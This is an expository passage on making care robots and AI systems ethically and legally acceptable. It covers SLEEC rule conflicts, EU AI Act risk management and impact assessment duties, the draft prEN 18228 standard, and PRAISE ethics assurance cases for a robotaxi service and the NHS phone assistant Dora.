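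The order of the exceptions matters because, in the logic Casadei and colleagues use, the robot goes down the list until it reaches a false condition, then obeys the line just before it. Distress therefore changes the outcome only when the user is undressed. According to *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), translating "unless" as "or" makes the rules logically inconsistent.

The rule is precise but open to objection, because an adult who wants her curtains open while she is undressed can have them open only if she becomes highly distressed. The robot could instead point out that she is undressed and ask whether she still wants them open, which would protect her from a mistake without overruling her.

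The robot also needs private information to follow the rule. To protect her from the neighbours' view, it has to know that she is undressed, probably by looking at her. To apply the last exception, it has to judge her emotions, and Townsend and colleagues note that this may create a legal duty to tell her that it is doing so. A translucent film on the window, which is an inherently safe design measure, would let in daylight and block the neighbours' view without any of this monitoring, and would make both exceptions unnecessary.

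### Finding rules that clash

A robot needs many such rules, and people from different professions write them. Software can check the rules for conflicts and redundancy. Two rules conflict if the robot cannot always obey both. A rule is redundant if the others already cover everything it requires. For example, "call for help within two minutes" makes "call for help within five minutes" redundant if both apply in the same situations.

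Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, demonstrate these checks on ALMI, a prototype home robot. Its developers chose its tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Two of its rules are, in plain words:

- After a smoke alarm, call emergency support within two minutes.
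- If a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

The two rules seem sensible separately but conflict if a woman falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The smoke rule then requires a call by the third minute, while the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. Checking software can find this sequence. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves time to call after an alarm.

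Their repair removes the conflict, but the woman's refusal then counts for only one minute after any fall, even if there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would respect her refusal for longer. Calinescu and colleagues also describe giving the smoke rule priority while the robot is running. The software can show that both repairs work logically, but people have to decide how long a refusal should count.

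Checking the whole rule set reveals a worse problem. The fall rule would stop the robot from calling help for an unconscious woman, because she cannot agree to the call. The revised rule forbids the call only if she is responsive and does not agree, so the robot needs a way to tell whether she is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

Other tools have detected similar conflicts. Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard (2026), in *SLEECinFRET*, combine a nursing home's ban on opening windows in freezing weather with a rule that the robot opens the window when a resident asks. Their tool shows that no robot could obey both rules if a resident asks on a freezing day. Mirani and colleagues fix this by making the robot obey the request only when it is not freezing. This protects the resident from the cold but limits her autonomy. Opening the window for two minutes while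 she sits under a blanket might serve both her safety and her autonomy better, but the home would have to relax its ban.

### How much the tools help

In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested a dressing robot's rules on a larger scale. Five experts, whose fields included law, ethics, psychology and engineering, wrote 14 rules, and the researchers added seven. The software found three conflicts and six redundancies, and the experts agreed that all of them were genuine. Removing or revising rules left a consistent set of 16. The conflicts arose mainly because experts used different names for the same capability, so they are stronger evidence that the software catches drafting errors than that it resolves moral disagreements.

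Getir Yaman and colleagues then checked a model of the robot's design against the five rules that applied to it and found that it broke one. If the user abandons dressing, that rule gives her two minutes to agree to try again before the robot calls support. But the engineers also required calls for support to go through within one minute. The software found a sequence in which the user falls, agrees to a call and then abandons dressing, so the robot cannot meet both time limits.

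A domain expert judged the one-minute limit too strict, and the proposed solution was to relax it. This satisfies the rule but could make a woman who has fallen wait longer for help she has agreed to. Letting a fall cancel the two-minute wait would avoid that delay.

Rule writers often make such mistakes. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, wrote 233 rules for several systems. The paper's tool helped identify 40 problems. Besides conflicts and redundancies, it checks for rule sets that still permit something harmful or prevent the system from doing its job.

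The results can be hard to read, since a checker may report a conflict as a long string of events and clock ticks. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, had a language model explain the problems and suggest repairs. Two groups of experts in fields such as law and ethics each worked on one rule set with this help, then on another without it. Both groups fixed all four planted errors with help, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25, but each fixed only two within the 25-minute limit without it. The groups were small, and the study measured whether they removed the inconsistencies, not whether their repairs were good for the robot's users.

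### Decisions for people

A consistent set of rules can still be bad. If the only rule were "never open the curtains", a consistency checker would find no conflict. People also have to specify what the rules must prevent and what the robot must remain able to do.

Obeying the rules correctly doesn't make them right either. De Sanctis and colleagues built software that enforces SLEEC rules while a robot is running, and it chose the expected action in all 750 test cases. However, the expected actions came from the rules themselves, and a test program supplied the conditions in place of the robot's sensors. In a real bedroom, the robot would have to infer whether a woman is "highly distressed" from her face, voice or heart rate. If the threshold is too low, the robot could open the curtains while she is undressed because she sighed, and if it is too high, the robot may not open them unless she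 screams.

The enforcement software took 76 milliseconds on average. That is fast enough for decisions about curtains but may be too slow for decisions during a lift, because the controller of the lifting robot AIREC issues a command about every 33 milliseconds.

Townsend and colleagues let stakeholders decide which principle matters most in each situation, rather than ranking the principles in a fixed order. Discussion may not resolve every disagreement. Stakeholders also have to decide when to stop adding exceptions to a rule, since nobody can list every situation in advance. Townsend and colleagues suggest stopping when further exceptions no longer increase confidence in the rule.

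Sometimes the right decision is not to build the robot. Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling a project if stakeholders cannot agree on the robot's rules, or if the robot would be of too little use without its objectionable capabilities. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) calls for an ethical review of the whole system, even when its rules are formally precise. For example, a robot that helps a woman dress could follow every rule about opening or closing the curtains and still replace the carer who would have been her only visitor that day.

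## Judging acceptable risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to decide whether the risk that remains after protective measures is acceptable. They must consider health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, in a single process. A manufacturer therefore has to judge the risk of a broken hip and the privacy risk of a bedroom camera under the same article, although the Act contains no scale for comparing them.

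An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. It is also high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as deciding on public benefits or selecting job applicants. Lifting people at home is not on that list, so the care robot would be high-risk only under the first condition, which we assume it meets.

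Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Courts have therefore had no chance to decide what "acceptable" means under these rules, and lawyers still disagree about it.

### One definition of risk

Article 3(2) defines risk almost exactly as ISO/IEC do, by the probability and severity of harm, but the Act does not define harm. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), partly fills this gap by interpreting a fundamental rights risk broadly, as any potential interference with a right. On this interpretation, the possibility that the technician secretly watches the woman undress is a risk even if she would never find out. If harm meant only damage that somebody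 suffers, a manufacturer could leave this possibility out of its list of risks.

The risk management duty is also narrower than classical safety in that it does not mention property or the environment. A robot that scratches furniture creates a risk in this sense only if the damage could affect someone's health, safety or rights.

### Article 9 step by step

Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. In the 2024 text, which the website AI Act Explorer reproduces, the provider must:

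1. Identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data from after the sale.
4. Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks.
5. Make sure that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the whole system, "is judged to be acceptable".

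The care robot's manufacturer would put falls, filming and misheard requests on the same list of risks. Foreseeable misuse would include a relative leaving the camera running to check on the nurse. After the sale, the manufacturer would look for problems it had missed, for instance in complaints from stroke survivors.

The measures follow the familiar order of design, controls, and information and training. Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. For example, the provider might decide that the robot may misunderstand no more than 5% of requests from any group of users. The speech model with a 15% error rate for stroke survivors would then fail, even if its average error rate was low. Setting the threshold first prevents the provider from relaxing it after seeing the results, but the provider could still choose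 a lenient threshold at the start.

The provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. If another EU law already requires a risk management process, as the law on medical devices does, the provider may combine that process with the one the AI Act requires.

Paragraph 3 of the article limits all these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. This excludes many systemic harms. For example, if a town council cuts its home-care staff because so many residents have robots, no change to the robot would bring the staff back. Read literally, the paragraph also has the odd result that a grave risk nobody could reasonably reduce would be exempt from the acceptability test. A more sensible reading is that a provider can nearly always eliminate a risk by removing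 the function that causes it. The manufacturer could remove the live camera feed, for instance, so it would have to judge whether the feed's risk is acceptable.

### The deployer's assessment under Article 27

The provider doesn't know exactly how each customer will use the system, so Article 27 requires some deployers, the organisations that use AI systems under their own authority, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The table compares the two duties, mostly as FRA describes them.

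| | Risk management (Article 9) | Impact assessment (Article 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Every provider of a high-risk system | Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some users of AI for credit scoring and for life and health insurance |
| Which systems | Products and listed uses | Listed uses only, except critical infrastructure |
| When | Throughout the system's life | Before use, with updates when something relevant changes |
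| What it covers | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect, the specific risks of harm, human oversight, and what to do if a risk materialises |
| Acceptability | The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable | Not among the required elements |

The last row is an important gap because a deployer could describe a serious risk accurately, explain what it would do if harm occurred, and complete the required elements without deciding whether to accept that risk. Other laws might still forbid the use. The deployer must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results, and a summary goes into a public database, with exceptions for policing, migration, asylum and border control.

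The provider's and deployer's assessments are supposed to complement each other. Article 13 requires providers to tell deployers how accurate a system is, how well it works for particular groups, and which conditions of use may endanger rights. A deployer may reuse an earlier assessment, including the provider's or one made for data protection. This saves work, but an error rate measured in one city may not hold in another where more people speak a second language.

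Article 27 would not apply to the care robot even if a city owned it and lent it to the woman, because the robot is high-risk as a product and not through a listed use. The city would have to rely on the manufacturer's assessment and data protection law. If the woman bought the robot herself, she would not be a deployer, since the term excludes personal, non-professional use.

The Act lists software that decides on benefits as high-risk, but the city using the Dutch tool Avola could argue that it is not an AI system under the Act's definition because it does not learn from data. FRA wants authorities to interpret the definition broadly because simple systems can also discriminate. It is equally concerned about a "filter" in Article 6, which exempts some systems with a listed use if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. For example, a tool that identifies an asylum seeker's dialect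 might count as preparatory, but if nobody corrects its mistake, officials may conclude that the applicant is lying.

### How far a provider must reduce a risk

The Commission's original 2021 draft of the Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that nobody could comply with this literally, because a provider can always add one more precaution.

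They support the argument with the history of medical devices, where EU law also used the phrase "as far as possible". In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that treated the phrase like ALARP, the British test that lets a company stop reducing a risk when the cost of a measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The international standards body ISO then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices reported that this made it unclear when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

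In practice, manufacturers showed that their measures were "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino find this term almost circular, since it seems to mean little more than good industry practice. They point out that Google announced it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepts to avoid falling behind OpenAI. If industry practice determines which risks are acceptable, competition can lower the standard for everyone.

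They would base the decision on reasonableness, a concept courts use in negligence cases. A court considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, what a precaution would cost, and how much it would reduce the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. The remaining risk may also be too high for a product that offers little benefit, even if the provider has reduced every risk as far as it can.

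Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge a strong objection to this. Engineers would have to make value judgements that even judges find hard, and their employers save money when the engineers underestimate a risk. The reply is to resolve uncertainty in favour of caution, as under ALARP, and to involve regulators and the people affected. This reduces the conflict of interest, but the company still makes the first judgement.

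The European Parliament proposed a more flexible text in 2023. The final version adopted only some of its changes:

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce risks through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Remaining risk | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
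| Experts and other stakeholders | Not in the acceptability rule | In the rule, when relevant | In a recital, when relevant |

The last change weakens the safeguard, because recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties. According to AI Act Explorer's *Recital 65*, providers should document and explain their choices and, when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders. The care robot's manufacturer might decide that involving older people was not relevant to its choice of camera, but it would have trouble justifying that decision in writing.

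The final wording can be read in more than one way. Since 2024, some lawyers have interpreted Article 9 through the economics of accident law, in which a precaution is required only if it is worth its cost. If a measure costs C and prevents n harms, each valued at V, the provider must take it when C is less than n × V. ALARP is stricter and requires the measure unless C is grossly larger than n × V.

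Suppose the manufacturer has sold a thousand robots and is considering two improvements, each of which would prevent two broken hips over ten years. If avoiding a broken hip is worth €50,000, either improvement is worth €100,000. Wider arms would cost €150 per robot, and a second set of arms would cost €40,000.

| Test | Wider arms, €150,000 in total | Second set of arms, €40 million in total |
|---|---|---|
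| Costs less than it is worth | Not required | Not required |
| ALARP | Required | Not required |
| "As far as possible", ignoring cost | Required | Required |

The final phrase, "in as far as technically feasible", seems to belong in the bottom row, since the second set of arms is technically feasible whatever it costs. Supporters of the economic reading reply that the phrase only requires providers to address risks through design, and does not set how much effort they must make. They also argue that the Act is meant to support innovation as well as protect people, and that a stricter rule would keep useful systems off the market.

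These arguments justify considering cost, but they don't show that cost and safety should have equal weight. Cost also counts under ALARP, which better suits a law meant to ensure a high level of protection. Under ALARP, the manufacturer would not have to spend the €40 million but would still have to spend the €150,000.

One version of the economic reading adds a second step, in which the provider weighs the remaining risk against the system's usefulness, so a medical device could be allowed more risk than a pleasure boat's autopilot. Opponents point out that the Act, unlike EU medical device law, contains no general rule for weighing risks against benefits. Parliament proposed weighing protective measures against the system's potential benefits and goals, but this is not in the final article.

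Supporters of the economic reading accept that they cannot put a numerical value on every right, so they combine numbers with qualitative safeguards. The provider uses several metrics for each type of risk, so that it cannot rely only on the one that makes its product look best. It describes in words what it cannot measure and records the trade-offs, and its senior managers make the final decision. Authorities would later judge whether that process was sound at the time, because people tend to think an accident was predictable once they know it has happened.

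For the bedroom camera, these safeguards would produce a useful record of who objected and why the manufacturer overruled them. But if authorities examined only the process, they would have no ground to intervene when a company carefully documented its reasons for a live feed that no woman in the trial wanted.

### Rights and benefits

Many lawyers would refuse to weigh rights against benefits at all. Suppose a city could recover an extra €2 million a year in wrongly paid welfare if its software selected families for investigation by ethnicity. These lawyers would object to comparing the money with the families' distress. They would say this discrimination is unlawful however much it saves, so the city cannot call it an acceptable remaining risk.

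The usual reply is that many rights can be limited. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit must be necessary and proportionate, as in the earlier test for the bedroom camera. It must also have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. FRA suggests ending an assessment by considering whether the interference is needed and whether the risks are proportionate to the system's practical benefits. The comparison should include other ways of reaching the same goal, including ways that use no AI.

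This test gives benefits a smaller role than a cost-benefit analysis does. If a pressure mat detected as many falls as the bedroom camera, no saving on remote staff would justify the filming. If the camera detected many more falls, the woman's safety could justify some filming, with limits on who could watch the footage.

Some rights allow no interference, however large the benefit. The Charter allows no exception to the ban on torture and degrading treatment. FRA gives a related example from asylum procedures, where "tests" of an applicant's sexual orientation offend human dignity. An AI system that performed such a test would be unacceptable even if it were perfectly accurate.

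The objection is right about violations that result from a system's design, but it goes too far if it also covers everything that might go wrong. Hackers could break into any camera with an internet connection, and any system that decides on welfare benefits could treat somebody unlawfully by mistake. If every such possibility were unacceptable, nobody could sell these systems. A provider should therefore first check whether the system would violate a right when it works as intended. If it would, the provider has to redesign it, however useful it is. The provider can then assess the risk of accidental violations under the rest of Article 9, by rating their likelihood and severity and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

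FRA notes that providers and deployers can assess risks to rights, but only courts can decide whether someone has violated a right. A manufacturer can test its brakes until it is confident that they hold, but it can only predict whether a judge would find the bedroom camera proportionate.

### A draft standard without fixed levels

Providers will probably look for guidance in prEN 18228, a technical standard for Article 9 that two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing. Using it will be voluntary, but under the Act a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

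CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (May 2026) builds on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management" and applies them to health, safety and fundamental rights alike. It still defines risk by probability and severity, and it keeps the usual steps from identifying hazards to judging the remaining risk. The process covers risks to people, not to the company, so it would exclude damage to the manufacturer's reputation.

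The draft requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. This is understandable, since one standard has to cover both exam software and medical devices. But two providers could follow the procedure and reach opposite conclusions about the same bedroom camera. An inspector can use the standard to see how a provider made its decision, but still has to judge whether the decision was right.

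A five-page annex covers fundamental rights, including how their protection varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. The annex addresses the hardest part of a provider's task, but it is "informative", which means that it offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

The draft also refers providers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it explains as what people currently accept as good practice in technology. Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised this idea in 2023. The idea is even less helpful for judging risks to rights than risks of injury, because a practice can be common in the industry and still be unlawful.

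CEN and CENELEC have been slow to finish the standard. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the committee completed a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission while still revising its scope. The public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, closed at the end of July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. In Germany, however, it ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

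CEN and CENELEC may skip the final vote on an AI standard if the enquiry goes well, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would then deal with the comments in the next version. Providers would get a standard sooner, but it might be published even if a group had found a serious flaw in the annex on rights.

Critics have focused on how CEN and CENELEC write these standards. One complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission had not made the process inclusive, transparent and accountable. It had not required the organisations to publish who sits on the committee or which interests the members represent, and the minutes were not public. The Ombudsman's letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and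 accountability*, said that a detailed reply of February 2026 had clarified several points but important issues remained.

This criticism matters because the committee makes choices about values as well as engineering. Fraser and Bello y Villarino observed that standards bodies consist mostly of people from the technology industry and have little experience with human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money to attend, and the rules limit their influence. ETUC's involvement shows that outsiders can take part, though a trade union confederation has more staff than most organisations of stroke survivors. ETUC also points out that the draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

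### What providers and deployers do now

Since providers and deployers will mostly assess their own systems, their assessments depend heavily on how well they understand fundamental rights. FRA investigated this understanding between summer 2024 and early 2025 through 38 interviews with 11 providers, 10 deployers, five organisations that were both, and 12 experts. The interviews covered AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

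None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also looked for bias, and FRA found that awareness of discrimination had grown since its previous study in 2020. But this awareness did not always lead to action. For example, one employer measured bias by gender and age but made no changes.

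Interviewees often overlooked the right most closely connected with their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. A provider of dialect-detection software saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later said that the software's evidence might influence the asylum decision.

Many interviewees relied on human oversight to catch mistakes. In its press release, FRA warns that overseers may trust a system too much or fail to spot its errors, and that the measures companies use are unproven. Interviewees wanted templates, training and clearer advice on measuring bias. One deployer had learned that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". A provider that sets its own criteria could abuse this freedom to choose metrics.

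The interviews do not show how common these problems are, because the sample was small and not representative. They also took place before the duties applied and while the interviewees were waiting for guidance, so companies may do better by the new deadlines. But the interviewees already worked with AI in sensitive areas, and several knew that their systems could affect people's rights. They struggled to turn that knowledge into an assessment, and a standard that lets each provider set its own acceptable levels of risk will give them limited help.

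### Serious incidents

An assessment made before the sale can be wrong, so the Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
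- infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The threshold for injuries depends on how bad the harm is, while the threshold for rights depends on whether somebody has broken the law, however minor the breach. The table applies the definition to the care robot.

| Event | Serious incident? |
|---|---|
| The robot drops the woman and she breaks her hip | Yes |
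| Its grip bruises her arm | No, because the harm is not serious |
| It sends images from her bedroom to the wrong family | Yes, if this breaches data protection law, even if nobody is upset |
| It understands stroke survivors worse than other users | Only if this breaches a law that protects their rights |
| She can no longer sort her own pills | Probably not, unless she becomes seriously ill as a result |

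This approach helps because the manufacturer cannot dismiss a privacy breach on the grounds that nobody suffered, and nobody has to decide how much humiliation is as serious as a broken hip. However, it leaves out ethical harms that no law forbids, such as a gradual loss of independence. Authorities may not learn that a thousand users have stopped making decisions for themselves, even though they may hear about a single misdirected photograph.

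The EU's main directive on disability discrimination covers employment, so it would not help a stroke survivor whom a robot misunderstands at home. A national equality law might, but the Act refers only to EU law. The draft standard refers instead to "applicable regulatory requirements", which could include national law. A provider that followed the draft might therefore record incidents that the Act does not require it to report.

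The manufacturer also has to decide whether to report a possible breach of rights before any court has ruled on it. Doctors can confirm a broken hip with an X-ray within an hour, but lawyers may argue for years about whether the robot's poor service to stroke survivors was unlawful.

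## Combining ethics and safety in one assurance argument

By the end of an assessment, the care robot's manufacturer has a hazard log, test results, a list of protective measures and notes from meetings with users. It still has to explain why these justify putting the robot in somebody's home. Engineers make that argument in an assurance case. Most assurance cases have dealt only with safety, but several research groups now use them to argue that a system is fair, or that its use is ethically acceptable overall.

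### Claims, strategy, evidence and context

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Habli and colleagues recount how other industries followed after their own disasters, most recently construction, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company argues that its system meets it. This suits industries that change faster than regulators can write detailed rules.

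The table shows the main parts of an assurance case, using the robot's lift.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | To state the property | The robot is acceptably safe when it lifts the woman from bed to chair |
| Context | To fix the conditions | A 60 kg user, one carpeted bedroom, the current software |
| Strategy | To explain how smaller claims support the main one | Take each hazard in the log and argue that the manufacturer has controlled it |
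| Evidence | To support the smallest claims | Brake tests and 300,000 trial lifts |

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim goes at the top, and the claims below it get narrower until evidence can support each one directly.

An assurance argument must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this explanation a warrant. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) give the example of a knock at the door, which is good evidence that your friend has arrived only if you were expecting your friend then. Similarly, 300,000 lifts of a mannequin support a claim about the woman only if the mannequin moves much as she does. Writers of assurance cases can easily leave out the warrant. Feakins and colleagues found a published argument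 that an AI system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, and it placed the evidence directly under the claim without a warrant.

Even a good assurance case can turn out to be wrong. For example, if a claim rests on tests with a mannequin and a user has muscle spasms that no mannequin can imitate, the manufacturer has to withdraw the claim or find new evidence for it.

### A robotaxi service and three matrices

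PRAISE, the argument pattern by Porter and colleagues, extends this method from safety to ethics. A pattern is a reusable template that a company fills in for its own system. PRAISE's main claim is that using the system for its intended purpose and in its intended context will be ethically acceptable. The claim concerns use because people can misuse even a well-designed system, and good use cannot make up for unethical development.

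Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The company first identifies who benefits. For each group, it records the kind of benefit, how likely it is and how much it matters to them. It then keeps checking that they receive the benefit, for example by having air quality measured if it has promised cleaner air. Porter and colleagues quote Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

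The company then lists the risks that remain for each group after protective measures, including stress, filming and lost income as well as injuries.

The autonomy matrix covers only the people most directly affected. The company considers whether the service manipulates or deceives them, whether they can consent, and whether they can stop a malfunctioning car. It also considers whether the cars respond to what matters to these people. A woman travelling alone at night, for example, might not want her taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. Pedestrians cannot each sign a consent form, so Porter and colleagues would let trustworthy regulators consent on their behalf.

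The table combines the matrices for three groups. Most of the entries come from Porter and colleagues.

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Convenient and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury in a crash, loss of privacy | No driver to talk to, and strangers may share the car |
| Pedestrians | Safer streets and cleaner air, if the service delivers them | Injury, stress, filming by the cars | They cannot opt out of sharing the street |
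| Taxi drivers | None, unless somebody provides them | Loss of work | They have to drive among cars they cannot influence |

The justice argument joins the matrices and has to show that benefits, tolerable risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are distributed fairly across all the groups. If the company considered only the totals, it might find large benefits and small risks without noticing that the benefits go to passengers and the risks to taxi drivers. The company also has to check that the service doesn't worsen existing inequalities, for instance because disabled people can't get into the cars or because poorer residents have to travel further to find affordable transport.

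### When one group bears only risk

Porter and colleagues adapt a rule from Hansson's work on ethical risk analysis to identify "problematic role combinations". No group may bear only risk. A group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive more benefits or compensation, and nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. If the company cannot meet these conditions, it should not deploy the service as planned.

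The invented figures below show how the rule can stop a service that reduces total injuries. Suppose pedestrians get no other benefit from the robotaxis. In the last column, the cars avoid the main shopping street by taking a longer route on faster roads.

| Injuries a year | Before robotaxis | Direct route | Longer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 40 | 15 | 28 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 26 | 18 |
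| Total | 60 | 41 | 46 |

The direct route cuts injuries by nearly a third, but pedestrians suffer six more a year and get nothing in return, so the company may not use it. The longer route satisfies the rule if the remaining benefit to pedestrians is more than minimal. But five more people are hurt each year than on the direct route, so someone who cares only about the total would prefer the direct route. The best reply is that the longer route leaves both groups safer than before, while the direct route makes passengers safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk. That reply would be much less convincing if the longer route caused 500 extra injuries.

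The company might avoid the choice by using the direct route and paying for better crossings. If the crossings reduced pedestrian injuries to 18, the total would be 33.

The rule also depends on how the company groups people. Most passengers are pedestrians at other times, so if the company listed "local residents" as one group, the convenience of the rides would hide the extra injuries to pedestrians. A wheelchair user who can't get into the cars faces the added risk of injury without the benefit of the rides. The company therefore has to look for people who share the streets with the service but never use it.

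Taxi drivers are a harder case because they lose work and gain nothing, so Porter and colleagues would require meaningful compensation for them, such as retraining or other jobs. A new tram line could also take work from taxi drivers, and few people would let the drivers block it for that reason. A defender of PRAISE could reply that the city should help the drivers in both cases.

Porter and colleagues also leave open how far along the supply chain to look. The workers who label street images for the cars, or mine minerals for their chips, may bear serious risks for very low pay. Including these workers in the assessment could block a large share of AI products, but if the company leaves them out, it cannot honestly claim to have considered everyone affected.

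### What nobody could reasonably reject

A service that passes these checks may still distribute its benefits and risks unfairly. Porter and colleagues consider its use ethically acceptable only if no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The word "reasonably" is essential because somebody will object to almost any decision. They take this standard from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who imagined people looking for terms that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. For example, a pedestrian could reasonably reject a service that raises her risk of injury to save passengers two minutes, but a slight loss of profit would not give the operator reasonable grounds to reject a lower speed limit near a school.

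John Rawls proposed a different thought experiment, in which people choose rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. In this case, people would design the service without knowing whether they would be passengers, pedestrians or taxi drivers. Porter and colleagues doubt that people in a real meeting could reason this way. They prefer that everyone share the aim of reaching an ethically acceptable result, and that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion focused on it.

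Participants in the meeting use a procedure called reflective equilibrium, also associated with Rawls. They compare their judgements about the case with ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until these fit together. For example, they might start from the principle that pedestrians deserve privacy and propose that the cars delete all video immediately. A lawyer then points out that a pedestrian who is hit would have no footage to support her claim. Everybody finds that unfair, so they agree that a car may keep the last 30 seconds, but only after a collision. They then go on to other questions, such as who may watch the footage.

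They stop when nobody has to make "unpalatable compromises" to accept the result. In the robotaxi example, the council might agree to publish air measurements and reconsider the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. The operator might guarantee privacy, and the taxi drivers might get retraining.

But actual agreement is different from the absence of reasonable objections. Taxi drivers may agree because they cannot afford another day off work, and an operator may insist on an unreasonable profit. Porter and colleagues recognise the danger that parties with "the deepest pockets" will dominate. An operator can launch in another city, whereas a pedestrian who lives by the station cannot easily move. Appointing an ethicist as chair does not remove this imbalance, especially if the operator pays the ethicist. The council could appoint the chair itself, pay residents and drivers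 for their time, and publish the final agreement with the reasons for each decision.

### The pattern applied to an NHS phone assistant

The first real system to which PRAISE was applied was Dora, an assistant that phones patients for the UK's National Health Service, mostly after cataract surgery. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) describes four workshops that worked through the PRAISE pattern for Dora. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page also uses Dora as its example. Porter and colleagues never tested PRAISE on a real robotaxi service.

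Some of the benefits had good evidence. Of 742 patients who completed a call, 445 (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. In a comparison with an ophthalmologist, Dora correctly flagged 94% of the patients who needed attention. At one site, the average time to follow-up fell from six weeks towards a target of three to four. This matters for the justice argument because patients who cannot use Dora, such as those who do not speak English, may still benefit from the appointments it frees.

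Dora's developer, Ufonia, had already used FMEA to examine risks to patients' health and data. The workshops drew attention to risks to clinicians, which had been studied less. A hospital can adopt Dora without asking individual clinicians, and they can do little to intervene once the calls begin. Yet a clinician might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or ignoring a right one. Kaas and colleagues describe people who take the blame for a system they barely control as a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

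Kaas and colleagues found no clear case of a problematic role combination, but this finding assumes that the limits on autonomy were not "undue". They supported the assumption by noting that patients and clinicians in the health service already have little say over many procedures. This argument is weak because the existing procedures may themselves restrict people unduly, a question they leave open.

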